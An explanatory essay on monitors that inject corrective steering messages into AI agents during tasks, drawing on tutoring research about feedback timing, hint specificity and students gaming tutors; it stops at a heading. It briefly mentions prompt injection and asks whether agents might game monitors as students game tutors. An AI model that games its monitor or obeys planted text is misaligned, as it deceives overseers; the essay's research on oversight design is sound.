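# Designing corrective feedback that a monitor injects into an AI agent during a task

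## Steering messages, monitors and the comparison with tutoring

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It reasons about what to do, calls a tool such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. The harness is the software around the model that runs this loop, executes the tool calls and assembles the text the model reads before each step. The trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results in one run.

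Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong before anyone sees the final result. A monitor is a program, or a second model, that reads the trajectory during the run and decides whether to step in. It can do so without ending the run, by adding a short corrective text to what the agent reads next. That text is a steering message, though researchers also write of guidance, advice, course corrections and interventions. (Elsewhere in AI research "steering" can mean changing a model's internal activations. A steering message changes only the model's input.)

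### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, which is a list containing instructions, tool descriptions, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the tool's output to the list, and sends the whole list back. Codex keeps every request stateless, so the list is the model's only input.

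*When to Intervene?* (2026) puts the same loop in notation. Let $g$ be the goal and $\tau_{\leq t}$ the trajectory up to step $t$. The agent draws its next action from

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t}),$$

where the policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over possible actions, given everything to the right of the bar. A steering message $m$ leaves $\pi$ as it was and adds one more thing to the right of the bar, so that the agent draws from $\pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t}, m)$. Whatever the message achieves, it achieves because the model reads it.

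Suppose a coding agent has to stop an online shop from charging tax twice on refunded orders. At step 1 it lists the project's files. At step 2 it opens `refunds.py`, which holds the faulty line, and at step 3 it searches the project for the word "tax". At steps 4, 5 and 6 it opens `refunds.py` again. Nobody has edited the file, so the harness appends the same text each time, and the prompt now holds four copies of it. At step 7 the agent proposes to open the file once more. A monitor that counts repeated actions detects this, and the harness adds a message: "You have opened refunds.py four times and it has not changed. State what you still need from it, or make the edit." The model reads this on its next call, and at step 8 it edits the file. This run is invented, but the habit is common. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*,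 call it "action revisit", one of the ten patterns their monitor looks for.

Harness builders save money by putting new text at the end of the list. A provider can reuse computation from an earlier request only for the part of the new prompt that exactly matches the old one from the start, so changing an early item makes the next call more expensive. Codex therefore appends a new message even when the user only changes a permission partway through.

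The appended text can take several forms. *AgentTether* (2026) watches agents for drift, and its harness attaches a correction to a tool result before returning it to the agent. If the agent has instead written ordinary text that would drift or end the run too early, the harness inserts a synthetic user message. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a developer's script can return text that the harness wraps in a "system reminder" and inserts in the conversation where the script ran. Claude reads the reminder on the next model request, but the user sees no chat message.

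### What a monitor can do about a proposed step

A monitor that checks a step before the tool runs has four options. It can let the action pass, let it pass and add a steering message (an advisory correction), discard it and send a message so that the agent must choose again (a replacement correction), or stop and call a human.

Strands, Amazon's open-source library for building agents, has built-in outcomes for three of these. According to Strands Agents' *Steering*, a developer attaches a handler to the agent, and before each tool call the handler returns Proceed, Guide or Interrupt. Proceed runs the tool. Interrupt pauses the run until a person approves or refuses the call. Guide cancels the call and sends the agent feedback, so it is a replacement correction.

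In an example from Strands Agents' *Lesson 7*, a customer-service agent can issue refunds. When the agent tries to issue one, the handler searches a ledger of earlier tool calls for a customer lookup and a check of the order history. If it finds no lookup, it returns Guide with the text "You must look up the customer first." The agent then looks up the customer and tries the refund again. A few lines of ordinary code are enough for a rule like this. For a policy such as "don't overpromise timelines", the lesson uses a second language model as the judge.

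In Strands, a handler can also give advisory corrections just before the harness calls the model. There is no pending action to cancel at that point, and Strands Agents specifies that Guide only adds the feedback as a user message.

The choice between advising and replacing changes what the agent reads and also what happens in the world. After an advisory correction, the agent sees the result of its action next to the criticism of it, but if the action deleted a database, the database is gone. A replacement correction prevents the damage. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) writes the agent's second choice as a draw from

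$$P_{agent}(A'_{i+1} \mid \text{history}, A_{i+1}, Y_i),$$

where $A_{i+1}$ is the rejected action and $Y_i$ the feedback on it. The rejected action stays in view, and the agent may propose it again. Strands puts no limit on such retries after a model response, and leaves it to the developer to count them and give up. Liu and colleagues divide the work by severity. Their monitor discards a step that would submit a patch without validating it, but lets a repeated reading go ahead with advice attached, since rereading wastes effort without necessarily doing harm.

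Amazon's own test gives some idea of what replacement corrections can do. Clare Liguori, an engineer at its cloud business, reports it in Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*. Liguori built five versions of a chatbot that renews library books and ran each 600 times, 100 in each of six scenarios. The chatbot had to check that a book was not recalled, use the borrower's real card number, renew for at most 30 days, confirm the renewal and stay cheerful. The version with steering handlers passed all 600 runs. The version with a short summary of the rules in its prompt passed 82.5%, and most of its failures came from skipping the recall check or the confirmation.

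The margin over the alternatives is smaller than it looks. A detailed written procedure in the prompt reached 99.8%, or one failure in 600, though it used about three times as many input tokens (the units of text a model reads). A fixed workflow scored 80.8%, almost entirely because it failed when users only asked which books they had out; it passed 96.6% of the time on the other five scenarios. In the steering version, a separate policy engine enforced the 30-day limit, and the handlers enforced much the same rules that the scoring then checked. The test is good evidence that code can enforce, at the moment of action, a rule that can be written down beforehand. The agent that keeps opening `refunds.py` is a harder case, because there is no rule for how many times it can read the file before that becomes too many.

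The messages in the library test also differ in specificity, meaning how much of the answer they give. One tells the agent to check the book's status before renewing. Another responds to a wrong card number by supplying the right one. Specificity ranges from "check this step" to the full answer. Tutors face the same choice with every hint, and they call the last hint in a sequence, which states the answer, the bottom-out hint.

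### Why tutoring is the natural comparison

In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn describes computer tutors as two nested loops. The outer loop picks a task, such as an algebra problem. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes and can give feedback or a hint on that step. A monitor corresponds to the inner loop, with an agent in place of the student and a tool call in place of the step.

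The tutoring systems in VanLehn's survey differ widely in when they give feedback. Andes, a physics tutor, colours each step green or red at once but gives a hint only when the student clicks for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor gives hints on request and also offers one after two wrong steps in a row. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits an answer. Sherlock, which trains people to repair aircraft electronics, interrupts only when a step would seriously harm the equipment or the student, and it blocks that step. An agent monitor modelled on Andes would give advisory feedback on every step, while one modelled on Sherlock would interrupt only to block a dangerous step.

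Two of VanLehn's definitions apply well to monitors. VanLehn defines a step as a physical event that the computer can observe, unlike a learning event, which happens in the student's mind. A monitor likewise observes an agent's tool calls and has to guess at what produced them. It can often read the agent's written reasoning too, but that is also output. VanLehn also counts a step as "incorrect" only if the tutor should comment on it to meet its current objectives. By this definition, reading a file for the fourth time is incorrect if what the operator wants from the run calls for a comment, even though there is nothing wrong with reading a file.

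Tutors must also decide when to keep quiet. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* explains that a student may flounder with too little help, but may disengage or fail to form lasting memories with too much. The risk of too much help is more immediate for a monitor, because a mistaken message can be a harmful intervention, meaning one that causes a run to fail when it would have succeeded.

The comparison with tutoring is also a reason not to ask too much of a monitor. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, written for a forum on teaching robots and software agents, VanLehn reviewed studies of human tutors and found the tutors' behaviour rather mundane. Tutors seldom work out what a student falsely believes, and in one study, detailed reports on students' misconceptions did not make tutors more effective. Tutors did teach better when told which pieces of knowledge a student still lacked. If agents are like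 students in this respect, which is uncertain, a monitor may help more by supplying the missing fact about refunds than by trying to diagnose why the agent keeps rereading.

### The FELT framework

Most work that applies tutoring research to language models uses the model as the teacher. For example, *Enhancing LLM-Based Feedback* (Stamper, Xiao and Hou, 2024) draws on decades of tutoring systems to improve the hints that models write for students. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the model as the student. It starts from a review of fifteen influential accounts of feedback in education and adapts them into a framework named FELT, for feedback, errors, learner and task.

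The task has a level of difficulty, a set of instructions, and either a closed or an open set of right answers. The learner is the language model. Its prior knowledge depends on its size and training, and feedback reaches it through further training or text in the prompt. Errors are the kinds of failure that a given task tends to produce, and a guess needs different feedback from a systematic mistake in reasoning. Feedback has a content, a timing and a source. Borges and colleagues point out that a language model receives information about the source only as text in its input, so the speaker's identity becomes part of the content. This also makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

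Content is the part they work out most fully. They divide it into four types, which the refund run can illustrate:

| Type of content | What it gives the learner | Example for the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Learner status | An account of how it is doing | "You have opened refunds.py four times without editing it." |
| Goal | The correct answer, or a model solution | "The corrected line is: refund = price." |
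| Procedural | Instructions for the next attempt | "Before reopening a file, write down what you need from it." |
| Peripheral | Background, or a clearer statement of the task | "In this project an order's price already includes tax." |

The message at step 7 combined learner status with a procedural instruction. Ten further dimensions describe how a message delivers its content, including how finely it addresses the learner's work, how much of the target solution it covers, whether its tone is positive or negative, and how much of it is new to the learner. Novelty is awkward to apply to monitors. The agent's prompt already contained the count of four readings, so the first half of the message told it nothing new, and any help the message gave came from making that count more prominent.

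FELT is a vocabulary based only on theory, as Borges and colleagues acknowledge. They had not tested whether all ten dimensions affect a model's response, or what difference timing makes. They also left out aspects of human learning that they thought had no counterpart in language models, including a student's feelings and the wish to look competent. A similar motive lies behind gaming, in which a student satisfies the tutor without doing the learning. Whether agents do something similar is an open question, which FELT does not cover.

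### What an agent can learn from a correction

The comparison with tutoring is weakest on learning. A student who takes in a hint keeps what they learned after the session, but an agent's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, stay the same throughout a run. There is therefore much less reason for a monitor to withdraw help gradually, as human tutors do when a student gains competence. Some tutoring habits don't transfer either. Human tutors rarely say "wrong" and often just pause before explaining, which VanLehn suspects will cause trouble when people teach machines.

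An agent can "learn" from a correction in three ways. The simplest is that the text stays in its context and influences every later step. This influence can lapse. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, Codex replaces the list of items with a shorter one, and a message from step 7 may not survive in its original words.

Someone can also keep a note for later runs. Claude Code loads a file of project conventions at the start of a session. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), an advisor model receives a list of failure patterns the agent has shown on other tasks and judges whether any fits what the agent has just done.

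The corrections change a model's weights only if a developer uses them for training, by having a later model imitate corrected runs or by rewarding it for better runs.

A correction can have three separate outcomes. It can fix the error, as when the agent edits `refunds.py`. It can improve later reasoning in the same run, so that the agent doesn't get stuck in a similar loop when it turns to the tests. It can also improve later runs, so that next week, on another bug, the agent reads the file once and then starts on the fix. A message can achieve the first without either of the others. One message in *From Uncertainty to Action* gives the agent a block of code to execute unchanged as its next step. That may well fix the error, but it gives the agent little to reason about. Another is an instruction to keep its failure patterns in mind for the rest of the task, which is an attempt to improve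 the agent's reasoning later in the run.

Tutors work for the third outcome because the student will sit the exam alone. Stamper and colleagues doubt that hints which end by revealing the solution do much for long-term learning, which would be a serious flaw in a tutor. The shop owner wants the tax bug fixed and may be happy with a bottom-out hint of this kind. Classroom advice about withholding help therefore applies most when an operator cares about the rest of the run or later runs.

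Agents sometimes notice and repair their own errors, which *When to Intervene?* studies as self-recovery. The agent in the refund run made its edit right after the message arrived, but it might have made the same edit at step 8 without the message. We could only find out whether the message caused the edit by comparing the run with others in which the monitor did not intervene.

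## When and how much to tell a human learner

Tutoring researchers can give several groups of students the same exercises and vary only the help, whereas a single agent run cannot show whether a message made the difference. Much of the evidence on timing comes from a computer tutor for the programming language LISP, which psychologist John Anderson's group built at Carnegie Mellon University. The tutor has rules for writing each part of a correct program and for reproducing common mistakes, and it compares every symbol a student types with what those rules could produce at that point. In its standard form, it interrupts at the first wrong symbol, explains the mistake, deletes it and makes the student try again. For an agent, this would be a replacement correction at every error.

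### Four versions of the LISP tutor

Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, compared a tutor that corrected students immediately with three versions that left more to the student. The test scores below come from a five-lesson run of all four versions, which they reported in 1991.

| Version | When the student learns of an error | Who decides when to fix it | Mean test score |
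|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate correction | At once, with an explanation | The tutor | 55% |
| Error flagging | At once, in bold type; explanation on request | The student | 55% |
| Feedback on demand | When the student asks | The student | 58% |
| No tutor | Only by asking whether the solution is correct | The student | 43% |

Students who were corrected immediately finished the exercises fastest, but all three groups with a tutor did equally well on the tests. In the 1991 run, the group without a tutor took about three times as long as the immediate-correction group, even though it left a quarter of the exercises unsolved. Anderson and his colleagues thought the unsolved exercises also explained that group's low test scores, because what students knew at the end depended mainly on which exercises they had solved and understood, and much less on how they had been helped.

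Students made little use of the control they had. When the tutor flagged an error, they fixed it immediately 80% of the time, though they were free to carry on. When the tutor waited for them to ask, in 90% of the exercises they finished a draft before asking.

The speed advantage seems to depend on how hard the work is. In an earlier experiment, *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) gave the four versions to 55 students for two introductory lessons, which most students could eventually get through without help. Neither time nor test scores differed reliably between the versions. Students who were corrected immediately typed the right symbol more often but took longer over it, perhaps because the tutor reacted so strongly to each mistake. Only 3 of the 11 students who could ask the tutor to check their code did so.

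The students without a tutor also rated the exercises easiest and were the most confident that they had learned the material. Their ratings were not reliably related to their scores, whereas in the two groups that were told about errors immediately, students who felt they had learned more usually had. This weakens the case for leaving learners to find their own mistakes, since those who hear of few errors may not know to look for any.

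### Faster practice, more errors afterwards

Schooler and Anderson (1990), in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, found that immediate correction can have a drawback that appears only once the help stops, so equal test scores are not enough reason to choose it. They taught beginners a simplified LISP, with feedback either at each error or after a complete expression. The next day, the same people solved new problems without feedback from the tutor.

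In the first experiment, people with immediate feedback finished practice in about 40% less time and did no worse the next day. But those with delayed feedback had little chance to catch their own errors. Feedback arrived as soon as they filled in the last symbol, and the editor sometimes made them delete correct code along with the mistake. They corrected only 7% of their errors before the tutor reported them.

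For the second experiment, Schooler and Anderson improved the editor and withheld the delayed group's feedback until the learner pressed a key to submit the expression. Learners in that group now corrected 37% of their errors themselves during practice. The immediate group still finished practice 18% sooner, though the difference was not statistically reliable. On the next day's problems, however, the immediate group averaged 45.3 errors and took 1,727 seconds, compared with 22.0 errors and 1,156 seconds for the delayed group. A third experiment gave a similar result, with 34 errors for the immediate group and 18 for the delayed group. The delayed group also corrected 34% of their own test errors, compared with 14% for the immediate group.

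One explanation is the guidance hypothesis, which Schmidt and colleagues had used the year before to explain similar results with physical skills. Immediate feedback guides learners past each mistake, so they never practise noticing and repairing mistakes themselves, a skill they need when the feedback ends. Schooler and Anderson add another explanation, that dealing with a message uses working memory and can push out the plan the learner was following.

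Schooler and Anderson illustrate this with a learner they call RM, who wanted the second item of the list (q a r s). RM planned to take the "tail" of the list, which drops the first item, and then the "head" of what remains. LISP works from the inside of an expression outwards, so "head" has to be typed first, but RM typed "tail". The tutor replied that it expected "head". RM entered it without knowing why, and then couldn't think what came next, although "tail" had been in the original plan. When the tutor supplied that too, RM said, "since it wants tail, I'll give it tail." RM stopped to work out why the solution was right only when it was nearly complete, and then solved later problems of the same kind without error. They point out that RM could easily have finished without that reflection, just by following the tutor's prompts.

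It's hard to say how general the penalty for immediate correction is. The second and third experiments had only 32 people each, and the five-lesson run found no penalty. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since Schooler and Anderson counted errors on the way to a solution, while the five-lesson run used the percentage correct on the tests. Someone who makes many errors and repairs them all could do badly on the first measure and well on the second. The choice of measure would matter in the same way for an agent that rereads a file six times before fixing the bug.

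### Letting a reasonable error run

Mathan and Koedinger (2005), in *Fostering the Intelligent Novice*, think it is a mistake to read Schooler and Anderson's result as a case for waiting longer before giving feedback. They would still give feedback promptly, but change the model of good performance that the tutor compares the student with. A tutor with an expert model flags any step an expert would not take, whereas one with an "intelligent novice" model allows certain reasonable mistakes, which the student is expected to notice and repair.

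They tested the idea with a tutor for spreadsheets. Suppose a column lists the hours each employee worked, starting in A3, and B1 holds the hourly wage they all earn. A student types `=A3*B1` for the first employee, which gives the right answer. When the student copies the formula down one row, the spreadsheet shifts both references and produces `=A4*B2`. The hours are right, but the wage now comes from the wrong cell. The student should have typed `=A3*B$1`, where the dollar sign keeps the row fixed.

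The expert version of the tutor steps in when the student enters the faulty formula. The intelligent novice version lets the student copy the formula and see the strange results. It steps in only if the student tries to move on without addressing them, and then guides the student through finding the error and correcting it. Students who used this version understood the principles better, retained the skill better and transferred it better to new problems.

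The spreadsheet tutor never leaves a student alone with an error for long. It steps in when the student fails to check, whereas the on-demand version of the LISP tutor gives no help unless the student asks. This difference makes the spreadsheet result compatible with Corbett and Anderson's. Immediate correction gets students through exercises quickly, but students who do the same exercises with other kinds of help may do just as well on an ordinary test. The extra benefit of leaving an error uncorrected comes from practice in finding it, which the spreadsheet tutor ensures.

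Metcalfe and colleagues (2024), reviewing earlier experiments in the *British Journal of Educational Psychology*, report that making an error usually helps people remember the right answer, as long as someone then gives it to them. The worry that a mistake will stick in a person's memory therefore seems mostly unfounded. Designers cannot assume the same of an agent, because it rereads the text of its own error on every later step.

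### How much to say

Once a tutor decides to help, it must choose how much of the answer to give. Many tutors give more with each hint. In the sequence VanLehn describes, the first hint points to a relevant feature of the problem, the next teaches the principle, and the last, the bottom-out hint, gives the step itself. For the double-taxed refund, the pointer might be "Look at what an order's price includes." The teaching hint would be "Prices here already include tax, so adding tax to a refund counts it twice." The bottom-out hint would be `refund = price`. Students who understand the pointer do the rest themselves, and the later hints let the others finish. However, students can also click through to the last hint without reading the earlier ones.

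Schooler and Anderson varied specificity as well as timing. Their directive messages named the function that belonged at the cursor, in effect a bottom-out hint for that step, while their nondirective messages said only that the learner's function was unexpected there. In the first experiment, directive messages reduced the average number of errors detected during practice from 35 to 22, but the advantage was gone the next day. In the second, they reduced practice time from 1,824 seconds to 1,265.

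Explanations had a similarly short-lived effect in the LISP tutor. Anderson, Conrad and Corbett reported in 1989 that students who received an explanation fixed their error at the first attempt 65% of the time, compared with 38% for students who learned only that they were wrong. On the final exam, the students who had received explanations scored 76% and the others 80%, a difference that could easily be chance.

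McKendree at first found the same with a geometry tutor, whose messages made practice easier but had no lasting benefit. McKendree then rewrote the messages to address specific gaps in students' knowledge, and in a second study the students also did better on the final test. Anderson's group suggested that the two tutors gave different results because LISP students had enough exercises to reach a high standard whatever messages they got, so good messages could only save time. Geometry students had a fixed number of problems, and some finished them without correcting a misunderstanding. An agent with a limited number of steps is more like the geometry students, so a message that names the missing fact could determine whether it finishes the task.

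Longer messages are not necessarily better. In 1989, Lewis compared terse messages with more conversational ones in an algebra tutor. Students did slightly better with the terse ones, but the difference was not reliable. They wanted to solve the problem and had little patience for reading prose from a computer.

This is part of the assistance dilemma, which Koedinger and Aleven described in 2007. Information from the tutor saves the student time and prevents errors, but it also removes a chance to work out the step. The dilemma has no general solution, because the right balance depends on what the student already knows and how hard the step is. RM, for instance, needed no help choosing functions and would have gained more from a reminder of the order in which LISP evaluates them.

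### When feedback lowers performance

The best-known evidence that feedback can do harm is Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis of 131 studies with over 12,000 participants. Feedback improved performance on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it, according to *On doctor-patient relationship and feedback interventions*, a commentary on medical teaching. The studies extended beyond classrooms, so the finding concerns feedback on performance in general.

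Their explanation is based on what the feedback makes a person attend to. *Feedback in medical education* describes the three levels of attention in their theory. At the lowest level, people attend to the details of the task, such as which strategy to try. At the middle level, they attend to effort, and try harder when they see that they have fallen short of a standard. At the top level, they attend to themselves, and may ask whether it's worth going on or whether their critic is credible. Feedback becomes less effective as it moves attention up these levels and away from the task. Pointing out a faulty formula therefore tends to help a student more than commenting on their ability, which draws their attention away from the formula.

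In *The Power of Feedback* (2007), Hattie and Timperley similarly divide feedback by whether it concerns the task (is the answer right?), the process (what strategy would get there?), self-regulation (how can you check your own work?) or the self (usually praise). They found feedback about the self the least effective. The studies they drew on gave inconsistent results on whether immediate or delayed feedback works better.

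Their estimates of the overall benefit were large. Researchers measure such effects as

$$d = \frac{\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_2}{\sigma_{pool}},$$

the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the typical spread of scores within them. Hattie's syntheses put $d$ between 0.70 and 0.79 for feedback. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, went back to the individual studies and arrived at 0.48. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that an average student with feedback does better than about 68% of students without it. The older syntheses had averaged whole meta-analyses, giving each the same weight whatever its size, and had probably counted some studies more than once.

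The new estimate comes from 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants, but the studies differ so much that Wisniewski and colleagues warn against treating feedback as a single kind of treatment. The effect of feedback depended substantially on how much information it conveyed, and was larger for cognitive and physical skills than for motivation or behaviour.

The findings on timing are mixed, but Shute's 2008 review, *Focus on Formative Feedback*, recommends immediate feedback for difficult tasks and delayed feedback for simple ones, and suggests considering a delay when the aim is transfer. This advice fits the LISP and spreadsheet results fairly well, but it's a rule of thumb. *Teacher Feedback Practices, Student Feedback Motivation, and Feedback Behavior* cites Shute for the view that the mechanisms connecting feedback to learning are still mostly unclear.

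### Predictions for an agent

If agents respond as students do, a monitor should give feedback early when later steps will build on the error. This is the best-supported prediction because it depends only on the speed advantage, not on lasting learning. An agent that misunderstands how a shop stores prices may write three functions and their tests based on that mistake, and each adds to the work it must later undo.

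Unlike most monitors, however, the LISP tutor had rules for writing correct programs. When students finished a program it did not recognise, only about 5% of those programs worked, so its interruptions were seldom mistaken. A monitor watching an agent repair unfamiliar software has no such rules, and if it gives feedback as early and as often as the LISP tutor did, it will sometimes interrupt an agent that was right.

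But a monitor should wait when the agent is likely to find the error soon by itself. With human learners, much of the case for waiting rests on how they perform after the help ends, and an agent whose weights stay fixed doesn't get that benefit unless someone keeps notes or trains on the run. Waiting also avoids unnecessary messages, though, and any message might derail a run that was going well. RM's trouble suggests how this could happen. An agent that has written down its plan can reread it after an interruption, so it may be less likely than RM to lose the plan, but it could still follow a correction it has no reason to believe.

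A rough calculation shows how the two predictions pull against each other. Let $c$ be the average cost of a message, including the runs it derails. Let $w$ be the cost of undoing and redoing one step, and $p$ the chance that the agent finds the error unaided within $k$ steps. Speaking now costs $c$. Waiting costs at most $kw$ in wasted steps, plus $(1-p)c$ for the message if the agent still needs it. Waiting is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

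$$kw < pc.$$

Suppose a message sets the agent back by five ordinary steps on average, and the agent has an 80% chance of finding the error within three. If redoing a step takes no more work than the step itself, waiting loses at most three steps and saves four on average, so the monitor should wait. If undoing and redoing each step takes twice as much work, waiting can lose the equivalent of six steps, and the monitor should probably send the message. For a step that deletes a customer database, $w$ is so large that no realistic chance of self-correction justifies waiting. Estimating $p$ and $c$ is difficult in practice because it takes many runs with and without messages. Experiments in which one model interrupts another can now test the human findings on timing more directly.

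Mathan and Koedinger's tutor suggests a way to delay feedback without a precise estimate of $p$. A monitor could let a faulty edit stand while the agent still has tests to run, and step in only if the agent tries to finish without running them. Its message would point out the missing check, giving the agent a chance to find the bug itself. This makes sense only where the tests would expose the error and the edit is easy to reverse.

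Even when the operator only wants the task finished, a bottom-out hint, which gives the answer outright, is reasonable only if the monitor is sure of the answer. If it is unsure, a pointer such as "check whether the price includes tax" is safer, because the agent can check and find out if the monitor is wrong.

The reviews also favour messages about the task over messages about the performer. Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that messages about the performer draw attention away from the task, but it's unclear whether a language model has anything like a self-image that could distract it. Wisniewski and colleagues' finding about information gives a simpler reason to expect the same result in agents. "You are being careless" doesn't help an agent choose its next action, whereas "`refunds.py` adds tax to a price that already includes it" identifies the error and its location.

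## Students who game a tutor

The experiments on timing and wording mostly assume that students use a tutor to learn. Some students would rather just finish the problem, which they can do quickly in two ways. They can guess, by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 or ticking boxes one after another, until the tutor accepts an answer. They can also click through the hints without reading them until they reach the bottom-out hint. Researchers call both habits "gaming the system".

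Gaming is about as old as teaching by computer. In *Gaming the System*, Baker traces the first report to 1973, when students worked at teletype machines. A high-school student called the behavior "sleazing", which was too rude for most publications, and the present name won a contest that Baker held. Gaming exploits loopholes without breaking a rule, so it isn't quite cheating. For example, test-preparation companies openly teach people to guess answers from the structure of SAT questions.

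### The 2004 classroom study

Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during two lessons with a tutor on scatterplots. An observer went round the class in a set order and watched each student for 20 seconds while appearing to look at someone else. A student counted as gaming only if they gave several wrong answers or asked for help several times in quick succession within the 20 seconds. The study collected 563 observations, about eight per student.

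| Behaviour | Share of observations | Students seen doing it at least once | Correlation with final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting about something else | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Gaming | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Doing nothing | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary activity, such as surfing the web | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

Only the correlation for gaming was statistically reliable. It was slightly stronger than the correlation between what students knew before using the tutor and their final test scores (0.32), and it remained at −0.34 after Baker and colleagues controlled for that knowledge and general achievement. Lost time can't explain it, since students spent nearly four times as long chatting as gaming the tutor.

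The eight heaviest gamers averaged only 8% on the first test and 44% on the final test. Another 24 students who never gamed had started just as low, at 7%, but reached 68%. Low starting knowledge alone therefore does not seem to explain the gamers' lower final scores. But with so few gamers, even a gap of that size could be chance, and observation alone cannot show that gaming caused it.

Estimates of how common gaming is depend on how long someone watches the students. *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) reports that 10 to 40% of students game, across several systems. In *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues ran a detector over the logs of a nine-session algebra course. It flagged 94% of students at least once, but less than 5% of the 20-second stretches it examined.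 Most students apparently game now and then, and a few game a lot.

### Why students do it

In the 2004 study, the heaviest gamers spent no more time on other distractions than students who never gamed, which is some reason to doubt that gamers lack interest in the subject. Baker and colleagues suggested that gamers might care more about their performance than about learning, or might give up on the steps they found hardest.

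Later work did not support the first suggestion. In *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues report two studies that found no link between gaming and performance goals. Passing moods mattered more, with a bored student about twice as likely as others to begin gaming in the next three minutes. The lesson mattered more still. Over a year of data, differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in harmful gaming, while stable differences between students accounted for at most 16%. In Vanacore and colleagues' data, students gamed "check all that apply" questions more than questions that required typing a number.

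Some of the incentive to game the tutor came from its scoring. The Cognitive Tutor, a family of mathematics programs used in many schools, estimates a student's skill from the first action on each step. A lucky guess therefore earns full credit, while a wrong one is penalized no more than asking for a hint. Guessing also makes the tutor's estimate less accurate. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) treats gamed answers as "poisoned" data because they are weak evidence of what a student knows.

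### When gaming does no harm

Students who already know how to do a step lose little by clicking through its hints. Koedinger and colleagues call this non-harmful gaming. They cite some evidence that it is associated with better learning than harmful gaming, which happens on steps the student doesn't know. A detector that Baker's group trained on tutor logs could distinguish the two.

Even on an unfamiliar step, clicking rapidly through hints can be sensible. A few students appear to skip to the bottom-out hint, treat it as a worked example and explain it to themselves. Their clicks look the same as those of a student who copies the answer, and only what they do next differs. One study of tutor logs found that students who spent a long time on bottom-out hints tended to learn more. This use of hints fits the idea that gaming may be an extreme form of self-regulated learning, in which students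 manage their own learning. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) takes up that idea.

### Slower hints

The simplest countermeasure to gaming is to slow it down. In 2005, Murray and VanLehn delayed each hint by ten seconds and advised students to ask only when they needed one. Vanacore and colleagues report that these students used fewer hints but performed no better overall. Those who started with little knowledge may have gained slightly, though the sample was too small to tell. According to LearnLab's *Baker - Closing the Loop*, the delay also appears to have led students to find new ways to game.

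Baker and colleagues warned in 2004 of such an arms race, and also that obstacles for the few students who game could hurt the rest. Vanacore and colleagues tested the second risk in a randomised trial with 1,976 seventh-grade students. Two of the trial's four groups worked through the same algebra problems. One group could ask for hints at any time and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other got no hints or feedback until the end of each problem set.

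The difficulty was to identify the gamers in the delayed group, since those students had no hints to abuse. Vanacore and colleagues used the immediate group to work out how gaming related to earlier test scores and other background data, and then estimated each delayed student's propensity to game, $\alpha$, where zero is average. The effect of the delay on the final test, in standard deviations, was roughly

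$$\tau(\alpha) = -0.10 + 0.10\alpha.$$

An average student therefore lost a tenth of a standard deviation. The delay neither helped nor hurt students at $\alpha = 1$ and could help only those above that, about 5% of the total. Even for them the benefit is uncertain, because under the model there was a one-in-ten chance that the delay was no better for gamers than for others. The delay was much more drastic than a ten-second pause and removed feedback as well as hints, so the result is poor evidence about short pauses, but it supports Baker's advice to aim countermeasures only at students who are gaming.

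### The Help Tutor

Aleven, Roll and their colleagues tried to teach students to use hints properly. Their Help Tutor ran alongside a geometry tutor and commented on how students sought help. Its hand-written rules for good behaviour included reading hints before moving on, and asking for one when a step is unfamiliar or an error is hard to fix. If a student rushed, a message might end "Try to slow down." If a student kept guessing at a difficult step, it might suggest a hint.

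Some evidence supported the rules. In an early version, students were always supposed to take their time, but in the logs, quick attempts by skilled students were associated with large learning gains, so the researchers revised the rules to allow them. Students who followed the revised rules generally learned more geometry, though not in every data set. In a study of 58 students, Roll, Aleven and colleagues also found that the program's assessments agreed with independent measures of help-seeking (*Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*, 2011).

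Koedinger and colleagues describe two classroom experiments, the second of which added video lessons on how to seek help. Students with the Help Tutor sought help better while they used it, at least for some kinds of action, but they learned no more geometry than students with the ordinary tutor. They also made no better use of hints on a later paper test, although they could explain the principles of good help-seeking better than the other group.

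The two groups did not differ in their first action on each new step, which they took before the Help Tutor had commented on that step, so the students seem to have complied with each message without changing how they worked. In interviews, they often agreed with the comments but disliked receiving them. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* suggests that students may already have the right skills but prefer a correct answer now to a possible benefit later.

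The result also weakens the evidence for the rules. Good help-seeking had correlated with learning when students did it unprompted, but when the Help Tutor prompted them to do more of it, they did not learn more, perhaps because students who seek help well without prompting are also the ones who think about the hints they get.

### Scooter

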